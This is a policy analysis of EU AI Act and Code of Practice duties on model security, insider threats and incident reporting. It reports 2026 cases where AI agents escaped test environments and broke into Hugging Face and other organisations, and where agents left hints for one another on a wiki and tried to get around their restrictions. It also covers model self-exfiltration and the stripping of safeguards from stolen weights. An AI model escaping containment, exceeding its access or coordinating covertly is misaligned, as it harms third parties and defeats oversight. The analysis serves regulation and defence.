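The Code is meant to make providers learn more about how others use their models. Tests must reflect the products planned for the model, and also products built on similar models if the signatory knows of them and can't rule out a similar use of its own model. In the Model Report, the signatory must explain its assumptions and uncertainties about how customers will use the model and build it into their systems.

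For monitoring after release, the Code suggests collecting user feedback and talking frequently with the people affected, who for the heating company would include the control room staff. The signatory must tell downstream companies and users about any direct channels for reporting serious incidents.

Monitoring works better for misuse than for accidents, because attackers often leave suspicious patterns in the provider's records. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), for example, describes groups that the company observed abusing Claude and estimates how far AI increased the speed, scale and depth of their attacks. A request to adjust a pump, however, looks normal whether the model's answer is right or wrong, and the provider may never learn whether an accident followed.

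The duty to cooperate is also weak. In the Code's recitals, signatories "recognise the importance" of working with downstream companies, possibly through agreements to share information. No specific commitment requires them to sign such agreements, and the Code can't oblige operators to answer because they haven't signed it. Operators may have good reasons to withhold information, since a detailed account of a plant's weaknesses would be useful to an attacker.

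A signatory must keep a detailed description of how its model fits into other systems, but only "insofar as the Signatory is aware" of this. It must also consider foreseeable uses of its model, which limits what a company could gain by not asking how its model is used. A company that advertises to utilities, for example, could hardly claim it didn't foresee use in a control room.

Gardhouse and colleagues expect AI agents to widen the gap, because the model's provider, the company that builds the agent and the company that uses it each hold part of the information. They call this the "many hands" problem and argue that disclosure by providers isn't enough to solve it.

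Even a short set of questions in a contract would replace some of the guesses in a provider's estimates, though the answers would not reveal a plant's weaknesses in detail. The provider could ask business customers whether they supply an essential service, whether the model can act without approval and how long the service could continue without the model. Direct customers could pass the questions on to the operators they supply. When people download an open model without a contract, the operator or a public authority would have to do the mapping instead.

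## How must the model itself be protected?

Whether a faulty model harms a hospital or a power grid depends largely on the operators. The provider has far more control over whether somebody steals the model or tampers with it.

Article 55(1)(d) of the Act deals with that danger. It concerns attacks on the model, not attacks that the model helps carry out. The provider must ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, such as the data centres that store and run it. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 115* lists threats to consider, including accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, cyber-attacks and theft. It suggests securing the weights, algorithms, servers and data sets with digital and physical access controls. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 114*, the duty is the same whether the provider offers the model by itself or inside a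 product.

The Act doesn't specify what level of protection is "adequate". For signatories of the Code, Commitment 6 and Appendix 4 largely define that level.

### What a thief gains

The filters, monitors and account limits that restrict the use of GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities run on OpenAI's servers, so a thief who copied the model could run it without them. The stolen model would still refuse some requests, but the thief could cheaply train it not to.

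*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the standard reference on the subject, draws on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it, which was reportedly $78 million for GPT-4. The thief then needs only the computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens for models of that time, and the model's architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights.

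A provider that relies on safeguards in its risk assessment is therefore also relying on nobody stealing the model. In the invented example of attacks on power grids, the expected loss was €475 million a year with safeguards and €750 million without them. If p is the probability that the weights are stolen and reach all the attackers, the expected loss becomes:

€475 million + p × €275 million

The company stays under its limit of €600 million as long as p, the probability of theft, is below 45%. If it keeps a fifth of the limit in reserve, p can be no higher than 1.8%, and no company can estimate its risk of theft that precisely. The company also can't recall or update a stolen copy of the model, so the extra €275 million would recur every year until defences improved.

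### The attackers a provider must resist

A signatory first sets a "Security Goal", which specifies the attackers its defences are meant to stop. Samwald and colleagues require the goal to cover external non-state attackers, insiders and any other attackers the signatory expects. The signatory must take into account its models' current and expected capabilities.

The Code's glossary describes the outside attacker as a group roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. The group already has major infrastructure for cyber-attacks but has no access to the company.

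This description closely follows the third of RAND's five classes of attacker. Each class corresponds to a security level (SL), so a company at SL3 can probably stop attackers of the third class. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions on which this table is based.

| Level needed | Attacker | Time | Budget | Must a signatory resist it? |
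| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | One person with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | Yes |
| SL2 | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Yes |
| SL3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | $1 million | Yes, this is the minimum |
| SL4 | 100 specialists with a state's resources | A year | $10 million | Only if the company expects such attackers |
| SL5 | 1,000 leading specialists with a state's resources | Years | $1 billion | Only if the company expects such attackers |

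State attackers are therefore not part of the explicit minimum. I think a company with one of the most capable models would still struggle to leave them out, because it has to include the attackers it expects. A hostile government that wants to cause blackouts has an obvious use for a model like Astra without its safeguards. But the Code doesn't say how well the company must be able to resist a government, and the difference between SL4 and SL5 is large. RAND believes that the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 operations of the kind SL4 covers every year, while only a handful of top-priority operations are of the kind SL5 covers.

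The argument against requiring SL5 is that it may not be possible yet. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a design for running models at that level, with strictly separated parts and hardware that lets data flow in only one direction. The operator would have to accept limited connectivity and fixed software, which would be hard to do for a popular online service that changes every few weeks. The technical requirements for this level are also new, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first version. If the Code had required SL5, the leading developers might all have declined to sign it.

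The minimum level of protection may rise as AI models improve. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal by the American think tank IFP, warns that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources. In the British government's tests on a simulated company network, a successful attack by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so a budget of €1 million would pay for thousands of attempts. The Code doesn't specify whether the ten professionals in its glossary have such tools. If they do, the required protection rises with every new model. Otherwise, two or three criminals with good AI agents may already be as dangerous as those ten professionals. Assuming that the professionals have these tools fits the Code's purpose better, since a company has to defend itself against the attackers that exist today.

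### Protecting the weights

Appendix 4 lists security objectives and a standard measure for each. A signatory can replace a standard measure with another that achieves the same objective, but must justify this in its Model Report. It can also introduce the measures in stages as a model becomes more capable.

Some of the measures are ordinary good practice, such as multi-factor authentication, email filters and regular software updates. Others are specific to model weights:

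- The company keeps a secure register of every device and place where it stores weights.
- It encrypts stored weights, and decrypts them only for legitimate use and only into temporary memory.
- It gives access only to the people and software that need it, and checks these permissions at least every six months.
- It restricts entry to data centres and other sensitive workplaces and inspects them regularly for unauthorised people and devices.

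The register matters because a company can't protect copies it has lost track of. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker mentions that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own laptops.

The Code also suggests limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Frontier models take up terabytes of storage, so a low limit makes them slow to steal. Suppose a model takes up two terabytes and its servers can send out no more than one megabyte per second. A thief would need 23 days to copy it, which gives the security team a good chance of noticing. At 100 megabytes per second, the thief would need less than six hours. A provider with millions of customers has to send out too much data to set a very low limit for the whole service, but it can set one for each connection to the weights.

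Appendix 4 does not list everything needed to reach SL3. RAND stresses that its lists are rough benchmarks and not a standard, but comparing them with Appendix 4 still shows where the Code is less demanding.

| Subject | Appendix 4 of the Code | RAND's benchmark for SL3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access to weights | Only necessary people and software, with multi-factor authentication | Also approval by more than one person |
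| Outside suppliers | No specific measure | Suppliers as secure as the company itself |
| Backup defences | No specific measure | Two independent layers of security |
| Attack exercises | Frequent, "as appropriate" | Well-funded elite outside team with access to designs and code |
| Protected hardware for weights in use | As appropriate | Not until SL4 |

A signatory's security measures as a whole have to meet the Security Goal, and the items in the appendix are only a minimum. If ten professionals could realistically steal the weights because a supplier's software is insecure, the signatory has to address that weakness, even if it has carried out every item in the appendix.

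### Insiders, including the model

RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. An employee with legitimate access is already past the outer defences, and so is an outsider who takes over that employee's account or laptop. The Code requires background checks on people who can read or change unreleased weights or might reasonably obtain such access. It also requires periodic tests of staff integrity and training on recognising insider threats. Reducing the number of people with direct access probably helps most, because it limits the damage even when a background check misses something.

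The Code's definition of insider threats includes AI models. A model could copy its own weights to an outside server, which the Code calls "self-exfiltration", or sabotage the training of another model. These threats overlap with loss of control, one of the four specified risks, but here the question is whether the company's systems would stop the model.

Background checks don't work on a model, so the main protection is a sandbox, an isolated environment in which the model can run code without reaching anything else. Like all software, sandboxes have flaws. In one of OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra was far better than its predecessor at exploiting components like those in the company's systems. The test measured how well Astra could attack when told to, not whether it would try to escape unprompted. But the result means a sandbox that was adequate for one model may not be for the next, so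 the company should test the sandbox against the model it is meant to contain.

To protect training from sabotage, the Code requires companies to check the training data for signs of tampering. An attacker who inserted material into the data might give a model a hidden weakness, which would affect every hospital or utility that used the model. RAND's levels are little help here because they deal only with theft and copying.

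### Who checks the defences?

The requirements for outside review are less strict for security than for dangerous capabilities, which independent evaluators normally have to test. A signatory needs regular independent security reviews only "if internal expertise is inadequate", which the signatory itself judges first. The largest developers have strong security teams and could conclude that they don't need outsiders. RAND's benchmark requires external reviews from SL2 upward.

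One argument for the Code's approach is that a reviewer who learns exactly how a company protects its weights could leak or sell that knowledge. But staff who built a defence are badly placed to notice what they overlooked, and a company can limit what each reviewer sees. The Code partly makes up for the weak rule by requiring frequent attack exercises and "bug bounty" programmes, which pay outsiders for finding flaws, though it requires both only "as appropriate".

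In the Model Report, the company must describe its Security Goal, all its security measures and how they achieve the goal. It must also explain how far these measures follow international standards or other guidance, such as RAND's report. The company also gives the AI Office any available reports from outside security reviews, subject to confidentiality.

### Why open models are exempt

Commitment 6 doesn't apply to a model if anyone can download the weights of a more capable one. For any other model, the duty lasts until the weights are publicly available or the developer has securely deleted them. A developer that plans to publish its model's weights must therefore protect them until it does.

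Nobody needs to steal a model they can download, and a criminal gains little from stealing a closed model if a better one is free. RAND likewise sees no value in securing individual copies of a published model and argues that the company should weigh the risk when it decides whether to publish. The Code's rules on acceptable risk also require this. An open release removes the duty of secrecy but makes the rest of the assessment harder to pass, since filters on the company's servers no longer help.

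However, the exemption is too broad in a few respects. The Code compares the models' "capabilities" without specifying which ones. A closed model might be worse than the best open model at most things but better at attacking industrial control systems, in which case its theft would still increase the danger. A careful company would compare the models one risk at a time, as it must when claiming that a new model is similarly safe to an old one.

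The text also doesn't specify who must have made the weights available. Under a literal reading, the duty to protect a company's best model ends if thieves post it online, and any less capable closed model becomes exempt too. This makes sense in terms of added danger, but it means that one company's security failure would relax the rules for its competitors.

My main objection to the exemption concerns tampering. Suppose a provider publishes a model's weights and also runs the model on its own servers for 200 hospitals. An attacker who secretly altered the copy on those servers could make it give dangerous advice, and publishing the original would not protect patients. The same attacker could shut the servers down. The exemption is justified for confidentiality, but it also removes the Code's protection against both attacks. Article 55(1)(d) has no such exemption, and other EU cybersecurity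 law may still apply, so a provider with hospitals among its customers shouldn't assume it can leave its servers unprotected.

The exemption limits how long the duty applies to a closed model. If open models were generally four to seven months behind the best closed ones, as AISI estimates they are in cyber ability, a frontier model could become exempt within a year of its release. Good security would then mainly provide a delay, which is still useful if utilities and software makers spend those months fixing their systems.

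### Two cases from the autumn of 2026

In the first case, the security start-up Cathedral broke into some of Anthropic's business systems. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Cathedral's researchers tried for a few days without success and then deployed AI agents, which got in within 12 hours through flaws in third-party business software. They reached salary information, meeting transcripts and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a limited set of systems but said these did not include source code or model weights.

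Cathedral reported its findings through Anthropic's bug bounty programme, the kind of arrangement the Code encourages. Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done, while Cathedral said it had kept its access to a minimum, according to Inc. Russia's summary of *The Washington Post*'s coverage. Anthropic's monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral came forward, and the company cut off access the same day. It switched the affected services back on only after the suppliers confirmed they had fixed the flaws.

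The intrusion took far less effort than the Code's minimum attacker could invest. Business systems and weights need different levels of security, so this doesn't show that Anthropic's weights were badly protected. It would be strong evidence of good protection only if Cathedral also tried to reach the weights. The intrusion does expose the lack of a measure on suppliers in Appendix 4. Alex Stamos, the head of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings and saw a gap in how Anthropic dealt with outside software. If such an intrusion reached a signatory's weights, the signatory would have five days to report it as a serious breach.

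The second case involved an alleged insider. On 30 September, OpenAI found a recording device hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Police arrested one of the company's engineers the following week, and prosecutors charged the engineer with trying to intercept conversations. OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

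The Code partly covers this by counting industrial spies among insider threats and requiring policies on removable media. But its background checks apply to people with possible access to unreleased weights, and its inspections for unauthorised devices are meant to protect the systems that hold those weights. Because both measures focus on the weights, they may not protect conversations in a conference room about how to build the next model.

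Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that such conversations are worth stealing because they can reveal valuable training methods. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, at least for language models. A spy can't get terabytes of weights from a conversation but may learn a training method in a few minutes. The thief would still need chips, data and skilled engineers to use it, so any harm would come more slowly and be less certain than after a theft of weights.

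Recital 115 lists algorithms among the things worth securing, but the measures in Appendix 4 focus almost entirely on model weights. A company could therefore follow the appendix closely and still lose the knowledge that lets a competitor or a hostile government build a similar model without its safeguards.

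## What must be reported when something goes wrong?

The AI Office needs to know quickly when a provider's defences or safeguards fail, for example when someone steals a copy of a model's weights or a model helps attackers cut off a city's water. The Act requires providers to report "serious incidents" but defines the term narrowly. Lawyers disagree about whether the definition covers the best-known cases of 2026, in which models under test broke into real organisations.

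### The duty and its two gaps

Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act (European Union, 2024) requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but sets no deadline in days. As of July 2025, only the EU and China required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

Under Article 3(49), an incident involving an AI system, or a malfunction of one, is "serious" if it results in one of four kinds of harm, even indirectly:

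- death, or serious damage to someone's health
- a "serious and irreversible" disruption in how critical infrastructure is run
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined.

The definition also refers to AI systems, although Article 55 regulates models. This often makes no difference, because a model in use is normally part of a system, so an agent that breaks into a company is covered. But a stolen file of weights is not a system, and it can be stolen without any system malfunctioning. The AI Act Service Desk's text of Recital 115 gives some support for covering the theft, since it refers to serious incidents caused by "the development or use of the model", but a recital can't replace the definition.

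The other gap is that the list of harms leaves out cyber breaches. A model could break into a hundred companies without it counting as a serious incident, as long as nobody was hurt and nothing valuable was lost. A breach counts only because of its consequences, such as stopping treatment at a hospital. It might also count if it exposes personal data, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU.

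The Code closes this gap for signatories by requiring them to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyber-attacks and the theft of model weights. The Commission's guidance also counts such breaches as serious incidents, but *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that this guidance isn't binding.

Even a signatory could argue that it need not report a breach that causes none of the four harms. Under the Code's glossary, the Act's definition prevails wherever the Act defines a term, and the Act defines "serious incident". The AI Office would probably reject this argument, because it would leave the Code's rule on breaches with almost no purpose, and signatories must interpret the Code in light of its purpose. Meta has a better case because it hasn't signed the Code, so only the Act's definition binds it.

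### The Code's deadlines

Samwald and colleagues turn "without undue delay" into four deadlines for the first report.

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
| --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights rules | 15 days |

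The limits of 2, 10 and 15 days match those in Article 73 of the Act, which covers high-risk systems. The Code adds a limit for cybersecurity breaches.

The deadline runs from the day the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved, which may be long after the event. The signatory must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. It can miss a deadline only "in exceptional circumstances", which the Code does not define.

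After the first report, the signatory must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. An incident counts as resolved once the signatory has adopted measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. The signatory must send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

Suppose a signatory learns on 1 March that its model was involved in a serious cyber breach. It must send a first report by 6 March and updates by 3 April, 1 May and 29 May. If it resolves the incident on 1 June, the final report is due by 31 July. The AI Office could wait five months for a complete explanation, although the updates must include new information as it becomes available.

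### What a report contains

The first report must cover:

1. when the incident began and ended
2. the harm and who suffered it
3. the chain of events
4. which model was involved
5. the material that shows the model's role
6. what the company has done or plans to do
7. what it recommends that the authorities do

If the company doesn't know something yet, it can say so in the report and send it anyway. The final report adds an analysis of the root cause, including the model's inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. It must also describe patterns in the company's monitoring data that could reasonably be connected to the incident.

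The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025. Its fields follow the Code's list, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. Companies may hesitate to put a failure in writing while they face possible fines or lawsuits. The Commission has tried to reassure them that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

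A signatory must set up its tracking before any incident occurs, because the relevant records may be lost or overwritten by the time it starts looking for them. It must also look beyond its own data, for example at police reports, news coverage, social media and research papers. It must keep the documentation for at least five years.

The Code defines a "near miss" as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Signatories use near misses in their own assessments, and a near miss can be a reason to repeat an assessment. But they don't have to report a near miss by itself to the AI Office. Incident reports include near misses only as part of a pattern behind an incident that did happen.

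Not requiring prompt reports of near misses wastes useful warnings. If a model reached a water utility's control system before an engineer disconnected it, the case might show the danger as clearly as a successful attack would. Unless the intrusion itself counted as a serious breach, the AI Office might not learn of it until it received an updated Model Report months later.

### A power cut that lasts a day

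A disruption of critical infrastructure must be reported only if it is both serious and irreversible. Suppose attackers use a model to cut off electricity to five million people, and engineers restore it after 24 hours. Almost everyone would call this disruption serious, but it isn't irreversible in the ordinary sense of the word.

The Act applies "irreversible" to the disruption of the infrastructure's management or operation, not to the effects on everybody else. A wider reading is possible, because some effects of the power cut, such as cancelled operations and lost production, are permanent. But if any lasting effect were enough, the word would exclude hardly any long power cut. The destruction of equipment that the operator can't replace for months fits the text better, though even then the operator will eventually restore the service.

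What the provider has to report under the Code therefore depends mainly on what else happened:

| Further facts about the power cut | Ground for a report | First report due within |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Part of the grid is beyond repair | Arguably, irreversible disruption | 2 days |
| Attackers caused it, with no lasting damage | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A patient dies when a ventilator stops | Death | 10 days |
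| Factories lose expensive machinery | Serious harm to property | 15 days |
| A model's honest mistake caused it, with no lasting damage | Probably none | – |

The last case is the most troubling because a model could cut off power to five million people by misreading a sensor, and the provider might not have to tell the AI Office. Accidents are also the risks that signatories can most freely leave out of their risk assessments, so a power cut like this could be missing from both the assessment and the incident reports.

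The two-day deadline is also a practical problem because the provider often can't know that soon whether a disruption is irreversible. A cautious company would report anyway and correct the report later. One argument for the high threshold is that it spares a small regulator from reports on every brief outage, which national authorities may already be handling. A threshold based on how many people lost service, and for how long, would also do this without excluding a national blackout.

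The Commission opened draft guidance on serious incidents for comments in September 2025, but it is meant for high-risk systems (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The draft mentions the duty in Article 55(1)(c) but expressly sets it aside (European Commission, 2025). A model provider can still borrow from the draft, since both duties use the same definition. For its own duty, the provider has the template and the brief, non-binding statement that cyber breaches count.

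Some incidents may fall under both duties. After the Omnibus, providers of high-risk systems that the AI Office alone supervises must report serious incidents directly to the Office, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*. A company that supplies both the model and the system could then have to report the same incident to the Office twice.

*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the draft for assuming that one system causes one incident. Its example is false data that enters several connected AI systems running a power grid and sets off a series of outages that no single system caused. The Code handles this somewhat better, because a model's indirect involvement is enough to require a report, but each provider would still have to discover that its own model was involved.

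### Grid operators have to report sooner

The operator in the example would have much less time to report than the model's provider. Article 23 of NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, requires an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. The reporting threshold is also lower, because a "significant" incident under NIS2 doesn't have to be irreversible.

| | Model provider under the Code | Infrastructure operator under NIS2 |
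| --- | --- | --- |
| What triggers a report | One of the events in the Code's list | An incident that causes, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss, or considerable damage to others |
| When the time starts | When the provider learns of its model's involvement | When the operator learns of the significant incident |
| First report | 2 to 15 days | 24 hours |
| Follow-up | At least every four weeks | 72 hours, then on request |
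| Final report | 60 days after resolution | One month after the 72-hour notification, or later if the incident is still going on |
| Who receives it | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | National cybersecurity team or authority |

The words "could cause" bring many near misses under NIS2, so an operator that stops an attack just before it causes a power cut may still have to report it. For sabotage and accidents without a cyber element, the directive on critical entities also sets a 24-hour limit for the first notification.

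Part of the difference is reasonable, because an operator notices at once when its customers lose electricity, while a provider has to work out whether its model was involved. If the operator discovers an attack on 1 March, its early warning is due by 2 March, its notification by 4 March and its final report by 4 April. If police seize the attackers' computers and the provider learns on 20 April that they used its model, the provider's first report is due by 25 April, three weeks after the operator's final one.

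The provider might learn sooner if the operator told it about the attack, but NIS2 doesn't require this, and the operator may not know that the attackers used AI. The authorities that receive the two reports would have to make the connection themselves.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, an American platform for AI development. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that OpenAI called it an unprecedented security incident. OpenAI later published a technical report and allowed an outside investigation. As far as is publicly known, the intrusion caused no deaths or injuries and did not disrupt critical infrastructure.

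*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the case from "a company blog post". He called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, said Europe had responded with "silence".

Senior Commission officials gave a different account on 31 July, though not in direct reply to Benifei. They told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission of their incidents before making them public, according to CNA's *EU says necessary to monitor high risk AI systems*. Both accounts could be true, because members of Parliament might not hear about a private message to the Commission. The officials also didn't say how far in advance the companies had informed the Commission, so it could have been as little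 as an hour.

OpenAI did file a formal incident report on Hugging Face with the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Without the filing date, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met the Code's five-day limit. The AI Office later judged that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient and sent both companies requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

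### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. A configuration mistake had left the supposedly isolated test environments connected to the internet, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic counted a fourth incident. It concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but found no attempt to hide their actions.

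Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had also entered another company's systems during a test, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026).

Google followed with its own disclosure on 18 September. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports Google's statement that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three companies, mistaking them for part of a test run by an outside laboratory. Fischer and Presta criticise Google for waiting nearly two months to tell the public, and for doing so only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for a comment.

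That delay alone doesn't put Google in breach of the Act, because Article 55 requires a report to the authorities, not the public. If the duty applied and Google had not told the AI Office either, it would have missed the Code's deadline by many weeks.

| Company | Real systems entered | Signed the Code's safety chapter? | Case for a duty to report | Known contact with the Commission |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
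| OpenAI | Part of Hugging Face's infrastructure | Yes | Strong under the Code, disputed under the Act alone | Formal incident report |
| Anthropic | Three organisations at first, later a fourth incident | Yes | Good under the Code if the breaches were serious | Told the Commission before publishing |
| Google | Three companies | Yes | As for Anthropic | None publicly known |
| Meta | One company | No | Weak, unless the breach led to a harm listed in the Act | None publicly known |

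The Commission knew about all four by 9 October. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, mentioned incidents at each of these companies when she addressed the AI Office's scientific panel that day.

### Does the duty apply to a model under test?

The companies could object that the Act doesn't apply to tests, because Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) noted that this raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape.

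A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico said that the Commission won't apply the rules during the test phase, but that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This is sensible, since the reason for exempting laboratory work no longer holds when the model reaches other people's computers, but it is less clear that the text supports it. The exclusion for laboratory work doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase suggests a planned trial more than an accident.

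The Commission can also point to the recital on incidents, which mentions a model's development as well as its use, and to the Code, whose signatories have promised to report incidents "along the entire model lifecycle". In any case, the exclusion shouldn't help a company if the model was already on the market when the company tested it.

The companies' other defence is that the intrusions caused none of the four harms in Article 3(49). Fischer and Presta think the definition arguably excludes the Hugging Face case for this reason. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report it, but warns that similar future incidents may fall outside the reporting duty.

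For the three signatories, the Code's rule on breaches makes the Commission's position fairly strong, but it is unclear when a breach is "serious". Taking over part of a platform that thousands of developers rely on probably qualifies, while briefly accessing one small company's test server might not. For Meta, the Commission would have to show one of the harms in Article 3(49) or persuade a court to accept its broader reading.

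American state laws have similar limits. California requires reports of "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. From the start of 2027, laws in New York and Illinois will set a shorter usual deadline of 72 hours. But according to Fischer and Presta, all three states define such incidents narrowly, and no escape so far has clearly met any of their definitions.

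### The incidents OpenAI didn't report

OpenAI appears to read the EU reporting duty narrowly. In September, independent security researchers revealed that its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. The researchers said the agents had looked for ways to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it couldn't confirm that they had tried to exploit anything. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office was in contact with the company but had not received a formal incident report.

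Another case involved DseWiki, a German website for developers. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used it to store results and leave hints for one another. Four researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). Some of the agents also tried to get around their own restrictions and exploit flaws in the site.

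News reports conflict on whether OpenAI told the Commission about the DseWiki case. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had submitted an incident report, and ABC Color presents his statement as a response to this case. Euractiv wrote eleven days later that OpenAI had not reported it. Regnier's quoted words don't name the incident, and he declined to say when the report arrived, so the report may have been about the Hugging Face incident instead.

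OpenAI's silence on both cases is defensible under the Act. Neither caused an obvious harm of the kind listed in Article 3(49), and a failed attempt to exploit a flaw is at most a near miss. But in May and June, weeks before the intrusion at Hugging Face, the two cases together showed that OpenAI's agents were acting on outside systems in ways the company hadn't intended. A duty to report near misses could have alerted the AI Office to this, if OpenAI had noticed what its agents were doing.

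OpenAI has since announced an internal framework for reporting such behaviour faster. It has also apologised to Australia. The company had waited a month to tell the government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and it sent the notice to a general public inbox. It admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. In the EU, a signatory doesn't need to finish investigating before it reports, because the Code accepts an incomplete first report.

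## How does the AI Office check an assessment, and what can it do?

The AI Office starts its check of a risk assessment with documents that the provider writes about its own model, since incident reports arrive only after something has gone wrong. If the Office still has doubts, the Commission can demand more information, test the model, order changes, take the model off the market and impose fines. By early December 2026, four months after these powers took effect, the Commission had publicly used only the power to demand information.

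### What the AI Office receives

A company that has signed the Code sends the AI Office its Safety and Security Framework and a Model Report for each systemic-risk model. Under Commitment 7 of the Code, the Model Report must contain:

- a description of the model, how the company built it and how it expects people to use it
- the reasons for releasing it, including why the risks are acceptable, what safety margin the company applied and what would make those reasons invalid
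- how the company reached its decision and whether outsiders had a say
- all evaluation results that help readers understand the systemic risks, with details of how the testers ran and scored the tests
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each of these evaluations
- the safeguards and security measures
- any available reports by external evaluators and security reviewers, or an explanation of why no external evaluator took part

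The samples let the AI Office see what the model wrote or did in a test, and random selection keeps the company from picking flattering examples. But five is a small number. If a software error spoiled 10% of the runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in five samples would be:

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

The AI Office would need 44 samples to have a 99% chance of finding the fault. The Code lets it ask for more, and it will have to if it wants to find any but very common faults.

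The company must submit its report by the time it releases the model, but it does not have to wait for the AI Office to read the report. It can submit the full report up to 15 business days later if the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company sends an interim report with its reasons for the release. The detailed evidence may then arrive three weeks after the public starts using the model.

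Providers send these documents through a secure platform called EU SEND, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Companies that haven't signed the Code use the same platform to explain how they intend to comply.

The public sees much less than the AI Office does. The summaries that signatories publish can leave out trade secrets and details that would help people get round the safeguards. A signatory doesn't have to publish a summary for a model that is about as safe as one it has already assessed, or safer. Some developers publish long system cards anyway, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra, but outsiders can't tell what else the AI Office receives.

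### Requests for information

Article 91 lets the Commission ask a provider for the documentation that the Act requires and any other information it needs to assess compliance, even if it doesn't suspect a breach. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first. A provider remains fully responsible for any mistakes its lawyers make when they answer on its behalf.

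A formal request from the Commission is useful even when the AI Office already has the Model Report, because the company then takes a much bigger risk by leaving something out. The Act's specific penalty for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information applies to answers under Article 91. It is less clear that the penalty applies to a report sent under a voluntary code, although a misleading report could also be evidence that the company has breached Article 55.

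Mätzler reports that the AI Office titled its first requests "Simple request for information". A provider could easily take this to mean that answering is voluntary. An analysis on the legal news site Mondaq explains that the Office can also send simple requests about AI systems under its supervision, which companies are free not to answer. Requests about models fall under Article 91, which requires the provider to supply the information.

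### Testing the model

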